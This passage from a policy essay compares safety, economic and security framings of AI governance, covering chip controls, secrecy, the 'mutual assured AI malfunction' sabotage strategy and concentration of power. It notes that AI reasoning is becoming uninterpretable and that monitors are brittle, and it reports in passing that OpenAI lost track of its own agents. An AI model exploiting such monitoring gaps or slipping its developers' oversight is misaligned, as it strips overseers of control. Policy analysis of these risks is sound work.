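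Rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Trump told an audience in the summit's host city that AI needs watching but that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments have agreed to exchange information but not to restrain their AI development.

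That is modest, though it may be a sensible place to start. Countries, like companies, find it easier to be careful if they can check on their rivals. Chip controls make checking harder because they give China a reason to hide what its developers can do. They may also slow those developers down, which would reduce the pressure on American companies to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

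### Secrecy can hide failures

Secrecy about an AI system can conceal the failures that most need attention, because people outside a company often find faults that its own staff have missed. A security official's instinct to keep a dangerous technology secret is therefore less suited to AI than to a bomb design, where it is plainly right.

Companies already work out of public view. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed first inside the companies that build them. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

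AI systems are also becoming harder to understand. Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he answered. A year earlier, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose written reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said nobody has a reliable way to monitor such a system. He said training another model to translate would be "very brittle", since people would have to trust the translator.

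The public knows what happened in July mainly because OpenAI let outside investigators publish what they found. A military laboratory would probably have classified such findings. Other developers would then not have known to look for the same weakness in their own tests.

Some secrecy is still necessary, for instance about methods that would help less careful companies catch up. A practical compromise is to let outside experts with security clearance see everything and publish their conclusions, even if the evidence stays secret. The public would still have to trust these experts, but they would have less to lose from bad news than the people whose work they review.

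### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, tried to connect AI safety with national security in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They start from the possibility that a country could automate AI research and pull far ahead of everyone else. Its rivals would have two reasons to stop the project. The country could dominate them if it kept control of the resulting AI, and they could suffer along with it if it lost control.

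They could try to stop it in increasingly drastic ways:

1. They spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider damage a training run.
3. They launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply.
4. As a last resort, they bomb the data centres.

Because each country knows the others could sabotage its AI projects, none should dare to race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think something like it already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack. They also want governments to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, as they do with nuclear material, and want the United States to make more chips itself so that it depends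 less on Taiwan.

The strategy is attractive because it treats another country's carelessness with AI as an ordinary security problem, which gives even officials who care only about rivals a reason to worry about loss of control. It also explains why a secret crash programme could make the country running it less safe.

Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack. With AI, it must strike before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about software. Peter Wildeford, who now works at the AI Policy Network, doubted soon after publication that governments would see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. A country that expected sabotage might spread its computers out or hide them, and one that feared it had waited too long might strike too early. Sabotage may also delay a developer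 by only a few months if it has copies of its work.

The events of 2026 make AI development look even harder to observe. If OpenAI could lose track of its own agents, and METR needed internal data to estimate Anthropic's pace, foreign spies can hardly count on doing better. In the strategy's favour, huge data centres are hard to hide, and a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government hesitate.

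Deterrence also influences only deliberate choices, so fear of an attack can lead a government to decide against a reckless project but can't prevent an accident in one that its leaders believe is safe. Delaying development doesn't by itself show researchers how to control a more capable system. VOA reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. The strategy could give researchers more time to work on that problem, but it would make sabotage between nuclear powers normal. Mutual inspection would be a much safer way to gain the same time, if the two governments could agree on it.

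### The risk of concentrating power

Some people worry more about governments controlling AI on security grounds than about the dangers this control is meant to prevent. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks governments will inevitably take more control of frontier AI, because the risks are real and no state tolerates private weapons for long. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on a few companies with enormous data centres that are easy to find. By contrast, they failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. A government could also use the best models to detect anyone trying to build others.

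Leicht expects this to happen in small steps, without anyone plotting it. An incident frightens officials, they overreach, critics force them to retreat partway, and some of the new control remains. The Fable affair fits this pattern quite well, since the ban lasted less than three weeks but Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models remained after the ban ended.

He sees a 2026 executive order as the next step. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models raise security concerns. Companies share those models voluntarily before release. Once officials have several weeks to examine a model, they can delay its release by taking longer over the tests, without formally banning it. The list of covered models will be classified, so people without clearance will find it hard to challenge the agency's judgement.

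This objection is more serious because solving the loss-of-control problem would not address it. A system that does exactly what its operator wants counts as safe in this debate, but it is also the ideal tool for an operator who wants to spy on opponents or stay in office. A perfectly obedient AI system would not refuse improper orders, as soldiers and civil servants sometimes do. Concentration of power therefore needs separate remedies.

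In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. This matters especially when AI is treated as a national security issue, because restricting a model's release leaves the government and a few approved companies free to use it. The Economist's editorial similarly argues that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in ability when the models came out.

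One reply is that power is already concentrated in a handful of companies whose leaders nobody elected, while voters can at least remove a government. This is a fair point against leaving everything to the companies, but it doesn't justify giving the same power to an intelligence agency that voters can barely observe.

A better reply is to divide the power. Leicht wants civilian bodies such as CAISI to keep a role alongside the intelligence agencies, and he wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon, even if waiting might produce a better law. He fears that legislators who wait for a crisis will give the president too much power, as he thinks they did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. He also favours protection for whistleblowers and a strong market of independent evaluators. If those evaluators test models better than the NSA does, the agency can't claim that only it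 has the expertise.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a law that would, by default, forbid the government from using AI in certain sensitive ways. To get an exception, the executive would have to describe the system to Congress, including its guardrails, permitted uses and who may operate it. Congress could amend the executive's proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary law. The ban would still apply to every other system.

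This would be slow, and a Congress that shares the president's party might approve almost anything. But the delay is partly intended when a government wants to automate decisions that are hard to reverse, and the description would also force officials to think about how they would keep control. Leicht concedes that none of his remedies would stop a government determined to ignore them. They are better suited to the more common case of officials who are frightened, rushed and willing to let someone else do the work.

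### The three frames side by side

Most governments mix the three frames, but each one leads to different choices when it dominates.

| | Safety | Economic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Harm from the AI system itself, including one's own | Lost growth and investment; ordinary harm to consumers | Hostile states, terrorists or criminals with powerful AI |
| Responsible body | Developers, under a regulator or independent evaluators | Companies, under consumer and competition agencies | National government, especially defence and intelligence agencies |
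| Main tools | Testing, audits, incident reports, licences | Investment, light rules, consumer law | Export controls, secrecy, protection against theft |
| Attitude to speed | Slow down when control is in doubt | Speed up development and adoption | Stay ahead, but restrict who gets access |
| Attitude to rivals | Cooperate against a shared danger | Compete for customers and investment | Outpace them, and talk mainly to avoid misunderstandings |
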